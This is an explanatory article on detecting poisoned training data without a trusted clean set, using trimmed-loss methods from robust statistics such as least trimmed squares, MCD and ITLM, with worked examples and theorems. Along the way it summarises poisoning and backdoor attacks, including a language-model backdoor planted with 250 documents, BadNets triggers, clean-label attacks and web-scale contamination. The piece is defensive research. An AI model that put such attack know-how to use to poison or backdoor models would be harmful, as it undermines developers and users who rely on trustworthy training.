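# Selecting clean training data by loss: what robust statistics implies when there is no clean reference set

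## Choosing clean training data when no example is known to be clean

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Most defences against it compare suspect examples with others already verified as clean. A decades-old method from robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with data containing gross errors, needs no verified examples. The method is to fit a model, measure how badly it fits each training example, and treat the ones it fits well as clean. Researchers disagree about how well this works on poisoned data.

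Suppose a team wants to train a model to sort news articles by topic. It buys half a million labelled articles from a vendor and scrapes more from the web. The team has never met the vendor's contractors, and anybody can put up a web page, so someone may have planted articles to change how the model behaves. The team doesn't know how many articles were planted, if any. Most published defences require a few hundred or a few thousand articles that are certainly clean. The team has none, because all its data came from these two untrusted sources.

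DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of the public web archive Common Crawl, found roughly 40,000 English-language items from the Pravda network, up from 37 a year earlier. The network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that almost certainly exist in part to shape the answers of language models. Presence in the archive does not prove that any model learned from the pages, since developers filter what they take from it. Developers can also recognize these pages by their web addresses and drop them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an earlier demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, by buying expired domains to which the collection still pointed. By contrast with the Pravda pages, those images' addresses would not have marked them as suspect, because the addresses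 were in the dataset before any attacker owned them. Futurism also describes a volunteer project, Poison Fountain, that tries to sabotage AI companies' models by feeding their crawlers poisoned data.

### Poison, loss and the bulk

A poisoned example is a training example that someone added or altered in order to change what the trained model does. A photograph that an annotator mislabels by accident is an ordinary error, even though it may look exactly like an attack in the data.

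The contamination fraction, written ε, is the share of poisoned examples in the training set, though papers calculate it differently. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) divide by the number of clean points, so their 3 percent means three poisoned points for every hundred clean ones, or 2.9 percent of the whole set. The difference is trivial at that level but grows with the contamination. Realistic values can be far smaller. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden behaviour in a 13-billion-parameter language model with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016 percent of its training text.

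Loss measures how badly a model fits one example. In regression, where the model predicts a quantity, the usual loss is the squared residual, and the residual is the observed value minus the predicted one. If a house sold for 310,000 and the model predicts 300,000, the residual is 10,000. Classifiers mostly use −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. This loss is about 0.1 at p = 0.9 and about 4.6 at p = 0.01. Loss depends on the model as well as the example, so refitting the model on different data can move the same example from one end of the ranking to the other. When the training data is poisoned, the model is also fitted to the poisoned examples, so they can shift the losses a defender hopes to use to find them.

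*High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) calls a data point an outlier if it departs from the usual assumptions or from the pattern of the majority. Outliers lie outside the bulk, the region where most clean examples lie, whether in their inputs, their loss or both. An outlier is not necessarily poisoned, since a photograph of a rare dog breed can be an outlier and still be clean. Poison can also lie in the bulk, at least by the measures anomaly detectors use. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era (2026)*, a survey, describes stealthy poison that looks statistically benign and evades those detectors.

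A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trained model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a coloured square in the corner of a picture or an odd phrase in a prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes backdoors from targeted attacks, which change the model's answer on a few chosen inputs, and from availability attacks, which make the model worse overall. Availability attacks usually show up in routine accuracy figures, but a backdoored model scores normally on ordinary test data because the trigger does not occur there. The team with the news articles therefore cannot rely on ordinary testing to reveal a backdoor.

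The defender in this setting has no clean reference set, which is a set of examples known to be free of poison. Some papers call this a base set. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) explains why many defences need one. A common way to check a model for a backdoor is to search for a pattern that, when pasted onto clean images, pushes the model as strongly as possible towards one class. To find wrong labels, a defender may look for the training examples whose removal most improves accuracy on a clean validation set. Han and colleagues count two well-known methods that need 100 clean examples and three that need 1,000. Another, De-Pois, uses a fifth of the training data by default, which is 10,000 images on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs.

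A defender could check a few hundred examples by hand, but the cost rises in proportion to the number checked, and careful inspection does not help much against some attacks. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional annotators, who did little better than guessing when the labels were correct and only the pixels had changed, missing more than 86 percent of the poisoned images. Han and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, in which a forensic expert examines a small number of examples and the defender uses both the confirmed poison and the confirmed clean data. This suits a team that can afford the expert and has already found some poisoned examples.

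### What the attacker changes

Zeng and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the example that the attacker manipulates.

Sometimes an attacker changes only the labels, which is called label flipping. For example, someone inside a labelling firm could mark photographs of cars as aeroplanes without altering the images. NIST notes that damaging a model's general performance this way may require poisoning a large percentage of the training examples.

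An attacker can also alter only the input and leave its correct label in place, which is called a clean-label attack. In feature collision, for instance, the attacker slightly changes a picture of one class until a neural network's internal representation of it is close to that of a chosen target picture from another class. A model trained on the altered picture with its correct label then tends to assign the target to the altered picture's class. It is often realistic to assume that an attacker controls only the inputs. In malware detection, as NIST points out, attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures or other outside methods then supply the labels.

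The standard backdoor attack changes both the image and its label. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that NIST lists as the first of its type, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a class the attacker chooses. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a red square and the label "dog". The trained model classifies a horse correctly unless somebody adds the square to the image, in which case it classifies the horse as a dog.

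These differences affect a ranking by loss. A car labelled "aeroplane" should have a high loss under any model that has learned what cars look like, but a picture with a truthful label has no such conflict between image and label. The loss of a BadNets picture depends on whether the model has learned the patch yet.

The scheme comes from classification and fits language models only loosely. In next-word prediction, each word is both a target and an input for predicting later words, so whoever writes a document controls both the inputs and the targets. Souly and colleagues, for example, built their poisoned documents from ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

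### Three goals and the errors that spoil them

"Clean the data" can mean fitting a good model despite the bad examples, finding all of the bad examples, or finding a small subset that is almost surely clean. A method that does well at one of these can be useless for another.

If the goal is a good model, removing poison is only a means to it. In Koh and colleagues' setup, the defender filters the data to get low error on test data. Poison left in the training set is harmless if it doesn't change the model. Removing clean examples does some harm, especially if they are unusual, because many features that matter for accuracy occur in only a few examples, as Khaddaj and colleagues stress. The defender also doesn't need to catch every poisoned example. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) isolates a set as small as 1 percent of the data when 10 percent is poisoned, and uses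 it to make the model unlearn the backdoor.

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned examples it catches. How much recall is enough depends on how many poisoned examples it takes to do damage. In the main experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, whatever the size of the model. If a defender must therefore get the number down to 100, the filter needs a recall of 60 percent when the attacker plants 250 documents and 99 percent when the attacker plants 10,000. The attacker can raise the required recall further by planting more. The defender also can't discard data freely to catch more of the poison. Han and colleagues ask a defence to stop the attack, preserve accuracy and discard little data, and they note that these requirements conflict.

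Hubert and colleagues call fitting well and finding the bad points "essentially equivalent" goals in classical statistics. A fit that resists outliers exposes them by their large residuals, and removing the outliers lets an ordinary fit succeed. They prefer to start with the fit because searching for enough good points is more feasible than finding every bad one. But the equivalence covers only outliers that affect the fit, and a backdoor can matter a great deal to a model's users while barely changing how the model handles ordinary inputs.

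The most important measure of a small clean subset is its purity, the share of selected examples that are truly clean. (This is the same as precision when "clean" is the label sought.) The subset can then serve as the missing reference set. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation (2025)* separates a clean subset from poisoned data so that defences designed for clean data can run. Wrongly rejecting clean examples hardly matters, since according to Zeng and colleagues a set smaller than 1 percent of the data can be enough. But even a few poisoned examples in the reference set can disable the defence that relies on it.

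Recall and purity can differ widely. Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's 100,000 examples are poisoned. A filter that discards 20,000 examples, including 950 of the poisoned ones, has a recall of 95 percent. But it also discards 19,050 clean examples and leaves 50 poisoned ones, perhaps enough for a backdoor. Another method that selects 1,000 examples, all of them clean, has perfect purity but doesn't identify which of the other 99,000 are poisoned. If 10 of its 1,000 selections were poisoned, its purity would still be 99 percent, but random selection would give the same purity on average.

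So purity means little until one compares it with 1 − ε, the purity of a random draw. The chance that k random draws contain no poison is roughly (1 − ε)^k. At ε = 1 percent, this is 37 percent for 100 draws and about 0.004 percent for 1,000. At the contamination level of the 13-billion-parameter model, 1,000 random draws would include a poisoned document only about once in 600 tries, if the poisoned documents were about as long as the others. The team could then choose its reference set at random and almost certainly get a clean one, even though a model trained on all the data would still acquire the backdoor. But the team does not know ε, so it does not know whether a random draw is likely to be clean.

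### Two kinds of small sample

"Small sample" also has two senses, and they cause different trouble.

The dataset may be small. If a clinic has 60 patient records and six are poisoned, its model would be unreliable even without the attack. A few points can change the fit substantially, and a clean record from an unusual patient may look as strange as a forged one. With only 54 clean points, it is also hard to locate the bulk of the data. More clean data would reduce all of these problems.

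The data may instead be plentiful and the wanted subset small, say 1,000 examples out of 100,000. The data can then determine the ranking model well, but the selection takes only the examples with the lowest losses, and the average losses of clean and poisoned examples are a poor guide to which examples those are. With ε at 1 percent, the dataset contains 1,000 poisoned examples, enough to fill the whole subset if the attacker can give them the lowest losses. Collecting more data does not help if the number of poisoned examples grows in proportion. A team can face both problems at once, for example when it wants 20 trustworthy records out of the clinic's 60.

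The literature is divided on whether loss can be used to select clean data. Trimming aims to recover the clean majority by fitting the model to the examples with the smallest losses (least trimmed squares, in regression). Hubert and colleagues rely on it for classical models, and *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) applies it to neural networks as well. Koh and colleagues show that an attacker who plans for the filter can place poisoned points so that they look normal and have low loss. Li and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues still treat loss as the right signal, but Li and colleagues compare it early in training, and Zeng and colleagues compare it on examples left out of the fit. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no filter can detect backdoors without assumptions about the data or the attack.

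## Classical trimming fits the majority and ranks points by residual

Statisticians developed trimming for data in which some records are badly wrong and nobody knows which. They mostly had misread instruments and faulty batches in mind, but their guarantees hold whatever values the bad records take, so in principle they cover deliberate poisoning too. The case for trimming starts from the fact that the most harmful outliers often fit the model well, which Hubert and colleagues note many people find hard to believe. If several bad points agree with one another, they can pull an ordinary fit close to themselves.

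### Why the worst outliers can have small residuals

Suppose six clean points lie on the line y = x, at (1,1), (2,2) and so on up to (6,6), and two poisoned points both lie at (12,0). Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, minimises the sum of the squared residuals. On these eight points it gives roughly y = 3.84 − 0.22x, which slopes downwards even though the clean points rise.

Under this line, the poisoned points have absolute residuals of about 1.25, the third and fourth smallest of the eight. The two largest, 3.46 and 2.62, belong to the clean points at x = 6 and x = 1. A defender who discarded the two points with the highest loss would lose two clean points and keep all the poison. Bad points can distort the fit so much that they no longer look unusual, which is called masking and has happened at (12,0). The same distortion can make good points look unusual, which is called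 swamping and has happened at x = 1 and x = 6.

The common check of deleting one point at a time and refitting to see how far the line moves doesn't help here. Deleting one of the poisoned points changes the slope from −0.22 to −0.10, because the other still pulls the slope down. Deleting the clean point (1,1) changes the slope more, to −0.35, so ranking points by the change in slope would put the clean point first.

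*Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) gives a larger example, in which thirty good points follow the line y = x + 2 with a little noise and twenty bad points cluster around (7,2). Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and its largest residuals belonged to good points. Three robust methods then in use gave almost the same line as least squares. Rousseeuw's own method, which minimises the median of the squared residuals instead of their sum, gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09. Rousseeuw chose the high contamination rate, 40 percent, to exceed what the older methods could tolerate.

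A harder test used real measurements of wood, with only 20 records and six coefficients to estimate. Rousseeuw replaced four of the records with outliers that were not extreme. Only one least-squares residual looked suspicious, and it did not belong to an outlier. All four outliers stood out in the residuals from the median-based fit.

Hubert and colleagues begin with the fit because it is easier to find a good fit than to search for the bad points. If ten points in a hundred are bad, about 17 trillion sets of ten could be the bad ones. But two good points are enough to draw a line, and both points in a random pair are good about 81 percent of the time.

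### Least trimmed squares and its relatives

Least trimmed squares (LTS) is the regression fit that minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals out of n. For any candidate coefficients θ, one computes all n residuals, squares them and sorts them from smallest to largest. The objective is then

r²₍₁₎(θ) + r²₍₂₎(θ) + … + r²₍ₕ₎(θ),

and the LTS estimate is the θ that makes this sum as small as possible. The user chooses h, somewhere between about n/2 and n. Another way to put it is that LTS searches all sets of h points for the one that an ordinary least-squares fit describes best. In the eight-point example with h = 6, the line y = x has an objective of 0, and no other line does.

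Ignoring the worst points is different from penalising them less. Suppose one minimises the sum of absolute residuals, so that a residual of 12 counts as 12 instead of 144. The sum for the true line y = x is then 24, because the line misses both poisoned points by 12. The sum for a line through (3,3) and (12,0) is only 12, so the poisoned points still pull the fit away from the true line. Rousseeuw's paper makes the general point that absolute values protect against an extreme output but not against an extreme input.

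The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) applies the same idea to data with no output to predict. It looks for the h points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures how much space a cloud of points takes up, so the MCD finds the tightest cloud of h points. The mean of those points estimates the centre of the data, and their covariance matrix, after rescaling, estimates its spread. One can then measure how far any point x lies from the centre m, relative to the spread S:

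distance(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)].

With the ordinary mean and covariance this is the Mahalanobis distance. With the MCD versions it is called the robust distance.

Hubert and colleagues illustrate the difference with factory data. When Philips started a new production line for diaphragm parts, thin metal plates for television sets, it measured nine characteristics of each of 677 parts. The ordinary distances put only a few isolated parts beyond the usual cut-off of 4.36. The robust distances showed a strongly deviating group from part 491 to part 565, about 11 percent of the total, and a marked change after the first 100 parts. Philips's engineers investigated and could interpret both. The ordinary distances missed the group because its parts had shifted the mean and stretched the covariance.

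However, a minority that stands out in this way is not necessarily bad data. In a survey of 132,402 objects in the night sky, ordinary distances suggested a single population, but robust distances showed two. The majority was mainly stars and the minority mainly galaxies, so a filter that kept only the well-fitting majority would have removed most of the galaxies.

Trimmed likelihood extends the idea to any probability model. Neykov and Müller, in *Breakdown Point and Computation of Trimmed Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Models*, replace the squared residual with −log p, where p is the model's probability or density for an observation, and minimise the sum of the h smallest values. If the errors are normal with a fixed variance, −log p is a multiple of the squared residual plus a constant, and the method reduces to LTS. For multivariate normal data, it reduces to the MCD. The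 same definition applies to classification, since −log p is also the usual loss of a classifier. Neykov (2025), in *Robust Statistical Modeling in Regression Settings via Trimming*, describes the trimmed observations as those that would be highly unlikely if the fitted model were true. If the model is badly fitted, the trimmed observations can be the clean ones.

### Leverage points

In regression, a vertical outlier has ordinary inputs but lies off the pattern that the majority follows. A leverage point has inputs far from the rest, so it pulls strongly on the fit. Hubert and colleagues call a leverage point good if it follows the majority's pattern and bad if it doesn't. In the eight-point example, the two poisoned points at (12,0) are bad leverage points. A point at (3,9) would be a vertical outlier, and one at (12,12) would be a good leverage point.

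Whether ranking by ordinary loss finds the poison depends heavily on where the poison lies. If both poisoned points lay at (3,9), the least-squares line would still rise, with a slope of 0.75. Their residuals would be about 4.4, and no clean point would have a residual above 2.1, so the ranking would identify the poison immediately. At (12,0), the poisoned points are horizontally far from the clean ones, so a small tilt of the line brings it close to them.

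Good leverage points are useful because a correct observation far from the others makes the estimated slope more precise. Their residuals are small under a robust fit, so trimming by residual usually keeps them, whereas a filter that removed all points with unusual inputs would discard them. To tell all these cases apart, Hubert and colleagues plot each point's residual from the LTS fit against the robust distance of its inputs. For 56,744 stars from the sky survey, the plot showed a large group of bad leverage points, although an ordinary analysis had suggested that most stars followed one trend. These points were giant stars, which behave differently from other stars.

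To flag outliers in regression, Neykov fits the model with LTS, divides each residual by a robust estimate of the typical error, and flags the point if the result exceeds 2.5 in absolute value. The error estimate needs a correction factor in small samples. The method ranks all n points, including those outside the final set of h, so a clean point left out of the fit can still be identified as clean. Neykov adds that analysts should study the outliers they find and, outside routine work, should not reject them automatically.

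### How much contamination trimming can withstand

The breakdown value is the smallest share of the n data points that an adversary must replace, with any values they choose, to push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. It is 1/n for least squares, because one bad point is enough, and about (n − h)/n for LTS.

To see why, suppose the adversary replaces at most n − h points. At least h clean points remain, and an ordinary fit to them has a finite sum of squares. The smallest trimmed sum can't exceed that, wherever the bad points are. Any h points used to score a line extremely far from the truth include some clean ones. If these are numerous and varied enough to determine a line, some of them have enormous residuals, so the extreme line can't have the smallest sum. The argument fails once there are n − h + 1 bad points, because every set of h points must then contain at least one of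 them. The adversary can move the fit arbitrarily far by moving the bad points.

With n = 8 and h = 6, LTS therefore withstands two bad points but can break down with three. No choice of h raises the breakdown value above about 50 percent. Rousseeuw points out that once the share of bad points exceeds that level, it is impossible to tell which part of the sample is good.

Setting h close to n/2 is safer but wastes data. *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* (Salibian-Barrera and Yohai, 2006) puts the efficiency of LTS at the 50 percent setting at about 7 percent when the errors are normal and there are no bad points, so LTS would need roughly 14 times as many points as least squares to be equally precise. Hubert and colleagues usually take h ≈ 0.75n, which tolerates 25 percent bad points, and they cite a textbook remark that 10 percent outliers is quite common.

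A second fit recovers much of the precision lost to trimming. One restores every trimmed point whose scaled residual is below about 2.24, then runs least squares on the enlarged set. For the MCD with ten variables and h = 0.75n, the equivalent step raises the efficiency to 94 percent for the centre and 88 percent for the spread. Without it, the efficiency for the variances is only 46 percent (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017, *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*).

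Setting h too high is more dangerous than setting it too low. Suppose the defender of the eight points expects only one bad point and chooses h = 7. Every set of seven points then contains at least one poisoned point. Dropping one of the poisoned points leaves a sum of squares of 27.2, but dropping the clean point (6,6) leaves 16.4, the smallest possible value. Exact LTS therefore discards a clean point and keeps both poisoned ones. The defender must know an upper limit on ε, even though no clean reference set is necessary.

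Trimming can distort a fit even when nobody has tampered with the data. Neykov and Müller fitted a model to 17 weekly counts of fatal aircraft crashes, using press coverage of an earlier crash as the predictor. With h = 11, the method trimmed the six highest counts, and the predicted number of crashes with no coverage fell from about 3.7 to about 3.0. The least likely observations in counts of this kind lie mostly in the long upper tail, so trimming removes real high values and biases the result downwards.

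The breakdown value can also be far lower than (n − h)/n if many records share the same inputs. Neykov and Müller give the exact value for linear, logistic and Poisson regression as

min(n − h + 1, h − N) / n,

where N is the largest number of records whose inputs fail, even taken together, to determine all the coefficients. If no inputs are repeated or otherwise aligned, N is just one less than the number of coefficients. In tables with only a few categories it is much larger. In their data on vaccination success, with nine records, three areas and two types of needle, N is 6, and no choice of h gives a breakdown value above 2/9. They tested this by replacing one record with u failures and no successes. As u rose from 10 to 1,000, the average change in the trimmed estimates stayed at 0.07, while the change in the ordinary estimates grew from 0.15 to 1.11. When they altered a second record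 in the same way, the change in the trimmed estimates grew as well, from 0.07 to 0.67. A clinic that records mostly yes-or-no answers would face the same difficulty.

Staying below the breakdown value only rules out unlimited damage. Salibian-Barrera and Yohai list the largest error that a given amount of contamination can cause in LTS at its 50 percent setting, for very large samples in which inputs and regression errors have a variance of 1. The coefficients can be off by 0.63 with 5 percent contamination, by 1.02 with 10 percent and by 2.02 with 20 percent. An error of 1.02 is as large as the effect of many real variables and may be enough for an attacker who wants a modest change in the model. Rousseeuw called a good breakdown value necessary but not sufficient for a good method. *A general family of trimmed estimators* adds that corrupted values can easily distort any likelihood-based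 fit if they are all consistent with the same wrong answer, so guarantees require further assumptions. Outliers that overlap the clean data are even harder to catch.

### The concentration step

Finding the exact LTS fit is expensive. With n = 100 and h = 75 there are about 2.4 × 10²³ sets of points to compare. There are cleverer exact methods, but Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues (2016), in *A practical approximation algorithm for the LTS estimator*, report that the running time of theirs grows as n to the power d + 1 once the number of coefficients d reaches three. In practice people use an approximation that repeats a simple operation called the concentration step. Starting from some fit, one

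1. computes the residuals of all n points,
2. keeps the h points with the smallest squared residuals, and
3. refits by least squares to those h points.

This never makes the objective worse. Write Q(H, θ) for the sum of squared residuals of the points in a set H under the coefficients θ. Let θ₁ be the current fit and H₁ its set of h points. Let H₂ be the set that the step keeps and θ₂ the new fit. Then

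Q(H₂, θ₂) ≤ Q(H₂, θ₁) ≤ Q(H₁, θ₁).

The inequality on the right holds because H₂ contains the h smallest squared residuals under θ₁, so no other set of h points has a smaller sum. The inequality on the left holds because θ₂ is the least-squares fit to H₂, so no other coefficients do better on those points. There are only finitely many sets of h points, so the process must stop. Neykov and Müller prove the result for trimmed likelihood the same way, with −log p in place of the squared residual. By a parallel theorem for the MCD, the determinant never rises.

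But the process can stop at the wrong fit. The table below gives the size of each residual in the eight-point example under three fits.

| Point | Least squares on all eight points | Trimming from that fit | Trimming from two clean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 2.62 | 3.16 | 0 |
| (2,2) | 1.41 | 1.82 | 0 |
| (3,3) | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0 |
| (4,4) | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0 |
| (5,5) | 2.24 | 2.21 | 0 |
| (6,6) | 3.46 | 3.55 | 0 |
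| (12,0), twice | 1.25 | 0.39 | 12 |
| Sum of the six smallest squares | 11.2 | 9.5 | 0 |

The natural starting point is the least-squares line through all the points. With h = 6, the concentration step drops the clean points at x = 1 and x = 6 and keeps both poisoned points. Refitting to the remaining six gives y = 4.5 − 0.34x, and the objective falls from 11.2 to 9.5, as expected. But the same six points have the smallest residuals under the new line, so further steps change nothing. The poisoned points now fit better than any clean point, so a defender who picked the two best-fitting points as a clean reference set would pick the two poisoned ones.

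If the process starts from the line through any two clean points, y = x, it succeeds immediately. The six clean points have residuals of 0 and the poisoned points have residuals of 12, so the step keeps the clean points and the objective is 0. The LTS solution therefore withstands two bad points out of eight, as its breakdown value guarantees. The process failed from the other starting point because the search did not find this solution.

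### Why the search needs many random starts

FAST-LTS, the standard algorithm, tries many random starts. For each start, it draws just enough points to determine a fit (p points for a model with p coefficients, counting the intercept, so two for a line). It then finds the h points closest to this fit and applies a couple of concentration steps. It keeps applying these steps to the few most promising results until they stop changing, then returns the one with the smallest objective.

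Small random starting sets are better than large ones because they are more likely to contain only clean points. In the eight-point example, a random set of six points is clean with probability 1/28, while 15 of the 28 possible pairs are clean, or about 54 percent. The 12 pairs that mix a clean point with a poisoned one all lead to a wrong fit, with an objective of about 7.7, 9.5 or 12. The pair of poisoned points doesn't determine a line, and adding a third point gives the same line as one of the mixed pairs. Even so, ten independent starts would all fail only about once in 2,000 attempts, and one clean start is enough because its objective of 0 is lower than all the others.

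For larger datasets, the chance that p random points are all clean is about (1 − ε)ᵖ, which shrinks quickly as p grows. When this chance is small, roughly 4.6/(1 − ε)ᵖ starts are needed for a 99 percent chance that at least one is clean. Salibian-Barrera and Yohai give the number of starts needed for 20, 50 and 100 coefficients at 20 percent contamination, and the other entries below follow from the same formula.

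| Coefficients (p) | Chance of a clean start, ε = 20% | Starts needed | Chance of a clean start, ε = 1% | Starts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 5 | 98% | 2 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 398 | 82% | 3 |
| 50 | 0.0014% | over 322,000 | 61% | 5 |
| 100 | 0.00000002% | over 22 billion | 37% | 11 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁹⁷ | about 4 × 10⁹⁷ | 0.004% | about 107,000 |

Random starts remain practical for models with hundreds of coefficients at 1 percent contamination, but at 20 percent they become impractical somewhere between 50 and 100 coefficients. For a neural network with millions of weights, they are impractical at either level.

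Even a clean start can give a bad fit, because if the points drawn lie close together, ordinary noise in their outputs can sharply tilt the line through them. Mount and colleagues prove that enough random starts give an objective within a constant factor of the best one, provided that the clean points are well spread and none lies too far out. They don't account for the improvement from concentration steps, so real performance may be better. They also warn that a fit with a nearly optimal objective can still have the wrong coefficients, since very different fits can have almost the same trimmed sum.

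Salibian-Barrera and Yohai tested how often FAST-LTS goes wrong. In one set of simulations, the true coefficients were all 0, and 20 percent of the points were outliers at an input of 100 and an output of 220, which corresponds to a slope of 2.2. With 100 points, two coefficients and 500 starts, the algorithm settled on a fit close to the outliers in 42 percent of the samples. A shortage of clean starts can't explain this, because about 64 percent of the starts would have been clean. More likely, the wrong line had the smaller trimmed sum in many of those samples. The outliers' slope of 2.2 is only just above 2.02, the largest error that this much contamination can cause even in a very large sample, so chance scatter in 100 points could easily give the wrong line the smaller sum.

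With five coefficients, the share of wrong fits fell from 69 percent in samples of 100 points to 12 percent in samples of 1,000 and 2 percent in samples of 5,000, but rose to 9 percent in samples of 10,000. S-estimators, which reduce the weight of badly fitting points smoothly instead of cutting them off at h, did better in the smallest samples, with wrong fits in 11 percent of those with two coefficients and 27 percent of those with five.

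In their 2017 review, Hubert and colleagues describe a version of the MCD that avoids random starts. It begins from six quick preliminary estimates of the covariance and applies concentration steps to each. It runs faster than the random version and gives the same answer every time. They recommend at least five data points per variable, so a clinic with 60 records would use at most 12 measurements. For data with more variables than points, they describe a variant that blends the covariance of each candidate set with a fixed matrix, and they report that it works well in simulations with up to 1,000 variables.

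## Trimmed loss for models trained on bad data

A neural network has far too many weights for the method of random starts, and an exact search takes even more computation. With 1,000 records and ten coefficients, the exact algorithm of Mount and colleagues would need on the order of 10³³ steps. Their lower bounds suggest that nobody will find a much faster method for the worst cases, even one that only approximates the best fit. Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026), in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, describe a penalised form of the problem as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. The paper proposes a new formulation because existing ones can take time exponential in the number of observations to solve.

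For trimming to work in machine learning, a low-compute search from one starting point has to be good enough. Shen and Sanghavi argue that it often is. Proofs for simple models support this, but most of them assume that only the outputs are corrupt, not the inputs.

### The concentration step with a general loss

Shen and Sanghavi call their algorithm Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization (ITLM). It takes a dataset and a number α, the share of examples to keep. It

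1. trains a model on all n examples,
2. computes the loss of each example under the current model,
3. keeps the αn examples with the smallest losses, and
4. trains on those alone, then returns to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

For a linear model with squared residuals and a full refit, steps 2 to 4 are exactly the concentration step, with h = αn. ITLM works with any loss and any training procedure, so it can also train an image classifier on −log p. But the trimmed loss is guaranteed never to rise only if each refit is perfect, which neural-network training doesn't ensure. Shen and Sanghavi also restart their networks from random weights in every round to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution, and this too can raise the trimmed loss.

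The bigger difference from FAST-LTS is the single start. ITLM begins with the fit to all the data, which in the eight-point example led to a line that kept both poisoned points. Shen and Sanghavi expect this start to work for neural networks because of the order in which such networks learn. On CIFAR-10 images with 40 percent wrong labels, their network was more accurate on the correctly labelled images than on the others, especially in the first passes through the data. Later it can fit the wrong labels too. For CIFAR-10 they therefore stop training early in the first four rounds, while the losses still separate the two groups, and train fully in the last four. (They rely on the same observation in a backdoor experiment.)

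### What the linear-regression theorem guarantees

Shen and Sanghavi prove that ITLM works for linear regression with d coefficients under these conditions:

- Clean outputs equal the true model's predictions plus noise of size σ, with extreme values about as rare as under a normal distribution.
- Bad examples can have any outputs, but their inputs are clean.
- The inputs are regular, meaning that every large enough subset of them varies in all directions and so determines all the coefficients well.
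- The clean share, 1 − ε, exceeds a threshold, for which they give no number.
- The retained share α is below the clean share.
- The number of examples n is at least of order d log d.

Let error(t) be the distance between the coefficients after round t and the true ones. Then, with high probability,

error(t + 1) ≤ κ · error(t) + c₁√κ · σ + c₂(ξ/n) · σ.

For arbitrary bad outputs κ is at most 1/2, so the first term is at most half the previous error. The last term falls toward zero as n grows, roughly as √(d log n / n) for inputs of ordinary size, but the middle term doesn't depend on n. With κ = 1/2 and unlimited data, the bound levels off at about 1.4c₁σ. If the clean outputs contain no noise, σ is 0 and ITLM converges to the true coefficients. If the bad outputs are random, κ falls as the fit improves, and convergence speeds up until the error reaches the level of the noise.

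The condition on α limits the harm a bad example can do. Suppose 800 of 1,000 examples are clean and α = 0.75, so that ITLM keeps 750. If 40 of these are bad, 710 are clean, and ITLM has left out 90 clean ones. We can pair each of the 40 bad examples with a different left-out clean example, whose loss must be at least as large. The clean example's residual comes only from ordinary noise and the current error in the coefficients, and the bad example's residual can be no larger. As the coefficients improve, bad examples therefore have to fit more closely to stay in the set. With α = 0.85, ITLM would have to keep at least 50 bad examples. If it also kept all 800 clean ones, there would be no left-out clean examples to pair with the bad ones, whose residuals could then have any size.

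The pairing also explains the floor. A bad output can stay in the selected set and distort the fit if it is as close to the true prediction as clean outputs are, and collecting more data at the same ε adds more such examples. Shen and Sanghavi confirmed in simulations that the estimate is inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't approach the truth as the sample grows. They used 100 coefficients, a true coefficient vector of length 1 and random bad outputs. With σ = 1, ITLM's error stopped falling as the sample grew, while the error of a fit to only the clean examples kept falling. With σ = 0.1, the two errors were close for samples of up to about 25,000.

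They also prove that, for a much wider class of models, the loss of the exact trimmed fit approaches that of the true parameters. But this proof assumes that the true parameters have the smallest trimmed loss in an infinite sample, and an attacker may be able to make that assumption false.

The linear theorem can describe only the last layer of a neural network, and only if the earlier layers stay fixed. It does not cover a network trained from scratch on poisoned data, because such a network learns its earlier layers from that data too.

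### Hard thresholding and trimmed likelihood

Bhatia, Jain and Kar had already analysed this loop, which they called TORRENT, for linear regression in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (2015). They trace the idea to Legendre, who in 1805 proposed rejecting the equations with errors too large to accept and solving again with the rest. In their analysis, an adversary sees the inputs, the true coefficients and the noise before choosing which outputs to corrupt and by how much. If the clean outputs contain no noise, TORRENT still recovers the coefficients exactly, as long as it discards a share β of at least ε and the inputs are evenly spread.

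The evenness condition compares small groups of points with large ones by summing the squared components of their inputs along a direction. After some linear rescaling of the inputs, the largest sum for any βn points in any direction must be less than 1/(1 + √2), or about 41 percent, of the smallest sum for any (1 − β)n points in any direction.

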